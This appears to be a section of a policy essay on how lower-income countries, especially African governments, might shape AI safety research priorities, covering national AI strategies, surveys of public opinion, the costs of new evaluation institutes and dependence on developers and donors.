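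Lower-income countries increasingly want a say in AI governance. At a Security Council meeting in September 2026, the Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister objected to receiving rules that developing countries had little part in writing (Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026)). But a government that gains a say may not use it to ask for research on the harms that hurt its people most.

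The best evidence on what African governments would ask for comes from Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*. They read 35 speeches and statements from ten countries and the African Union, along with AI strategies or policy frameworks from 13 countries and the Union. Every strategy put a high emphasis on development. Attention to safety varied much more:

| Attention to safety in the strategy | Countries |
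|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium to high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

When governments did discuss safety, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cyberattacks and lost jobs. They paid little attention to the concentration of power or the dangers of increasingly capable models. Greater African influence would therefore probably shift research towards present harms, as critics such as Orembo want, but it might also shift money from safety to adoption.

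These ratings are the two researchers' judgements of public documents, so they don't show what governments spend or do. Ethiopia's strategy, for example, rated medium to high on safety, while its leaders' speeches rated low. The selection also left out some material because of language. It covered only statements mainly about AI, so it might have missed a minister discussing online fraud at a banking conference.

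Iluobe and Selvan point out that disinformation and misuse of surveillance are already happening, so they think the idea that safety is a luxury for countries without clinics and electricity is only part of the explanation. Governments may also have reasons to avoid some subjects. Segun and colleagues report that activists in Uganda worry about facial recognition cameras, which police credit with helping them arrest more than 836 suspects. A government that relies on such cameras is unlikely to propose their risks as a research priority.

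Civil society groups would choose different priorities. In July 2026 the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) called for an end to "AI extractivism", more responsibility for rich countries, accountability for companies, fairer rules on data, and public computing power. These demands are mainly about power and fairness. Meeting them might reduce a great deal of harm, but they can't be used to tell whether fraud or medical errors do more damage.

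Surveys suggest that people in some lower-income countries are optimistic about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China and 80% in Indonesia thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. But online surveys in countries such as Indonesia tend to reach people who are richer, more urban and better educated than average. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, only 12% of Kenyans and 14% of Indians said they had heard a lot about AI, against about half of Americans.

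People's general optimism about AI is also weak evidence of which harms they want researchers to study first. They can't rank a danger they haven't heard of, so asking households what losses they have suffered would be a better guide than asking what they think of AI.

Health research is a more encouraging precedent, since Yegros-Yegros and colleagues found that research in the poorest countries largely matches the local disease burden. Funding researchers in Malawi may therefore match AI safety research to local needs better than giving Malawi's government another seat at a summit. The precedent is imperfect, because health researchers can consult estimates of disease burden and AI researchers have no equivalent.

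### The costs of new institutions

New institutes would compete for very few qualified people. Suppose six countries have 24 AI evaluators between them. If each country sets up its own institute and assigns two evaluators to management and dealing with companies, 12 are left to test AI systems. A joint institute that needed four for the same jobs would leave 20. But it might neglect the smaller members' languages, and an evaluator who moved there from a national regulator could leave nobody in their own country to act on the results.

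Duplication is already a concern. At the launch of the Global South network, Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the responsible AI centre at IIT Madras, one of the network's founding partners, noted that several other networks were starting at the same time. The UN is building another for training and cooperation, and more than 20 countries had nominated centres for it by July 2026. Some overlap is useful, since two independent tests are more convincing than one, but it would be wasteful for six groups to write separate Swahili benchmarks while nobody tests Wolof.

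Local evaluators would also depend on the companies they examine. Anyone can test how a public chatbot answers in Hausa, but only the developer can provide unreleased models or usage records. Regional computing pools would help evaluators test models that anyone can download, but would not give them access to closed models.

Governments could use their buying power to reduce this dependence. A ministry could refuse to buy a system unless the seller allowed independent tests in local languages. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants the ability to cut off a model in an emergency to be "a condition of the sale". Barbados, with under 300,000 people, has little bargaining power alone, but Latin American and Caribbean countries have bought vaccines jointly since the late 1970s, and they could buy AI systems in a similar way.

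Foreign funding also creates dependence on donors. Viergever cites evidence that outside donors influenced how WHO divided its budget, and the proposed Global Fund for AI would give donors seats on its committee. A research group in Nairobi that relies on one American foundation may find it easier to get a grant to study frontier models than welfare software, even if it considers the software more urgent.

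Outside money can pull research away from local needs, but Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that philanthropists helped medical researchers in lower-income countries study their own populations' illnesses. An AI funder could try to do the same by giving a local panel a fixed budget for several years and letting it choose the projects, including ones the funder would have rejected.
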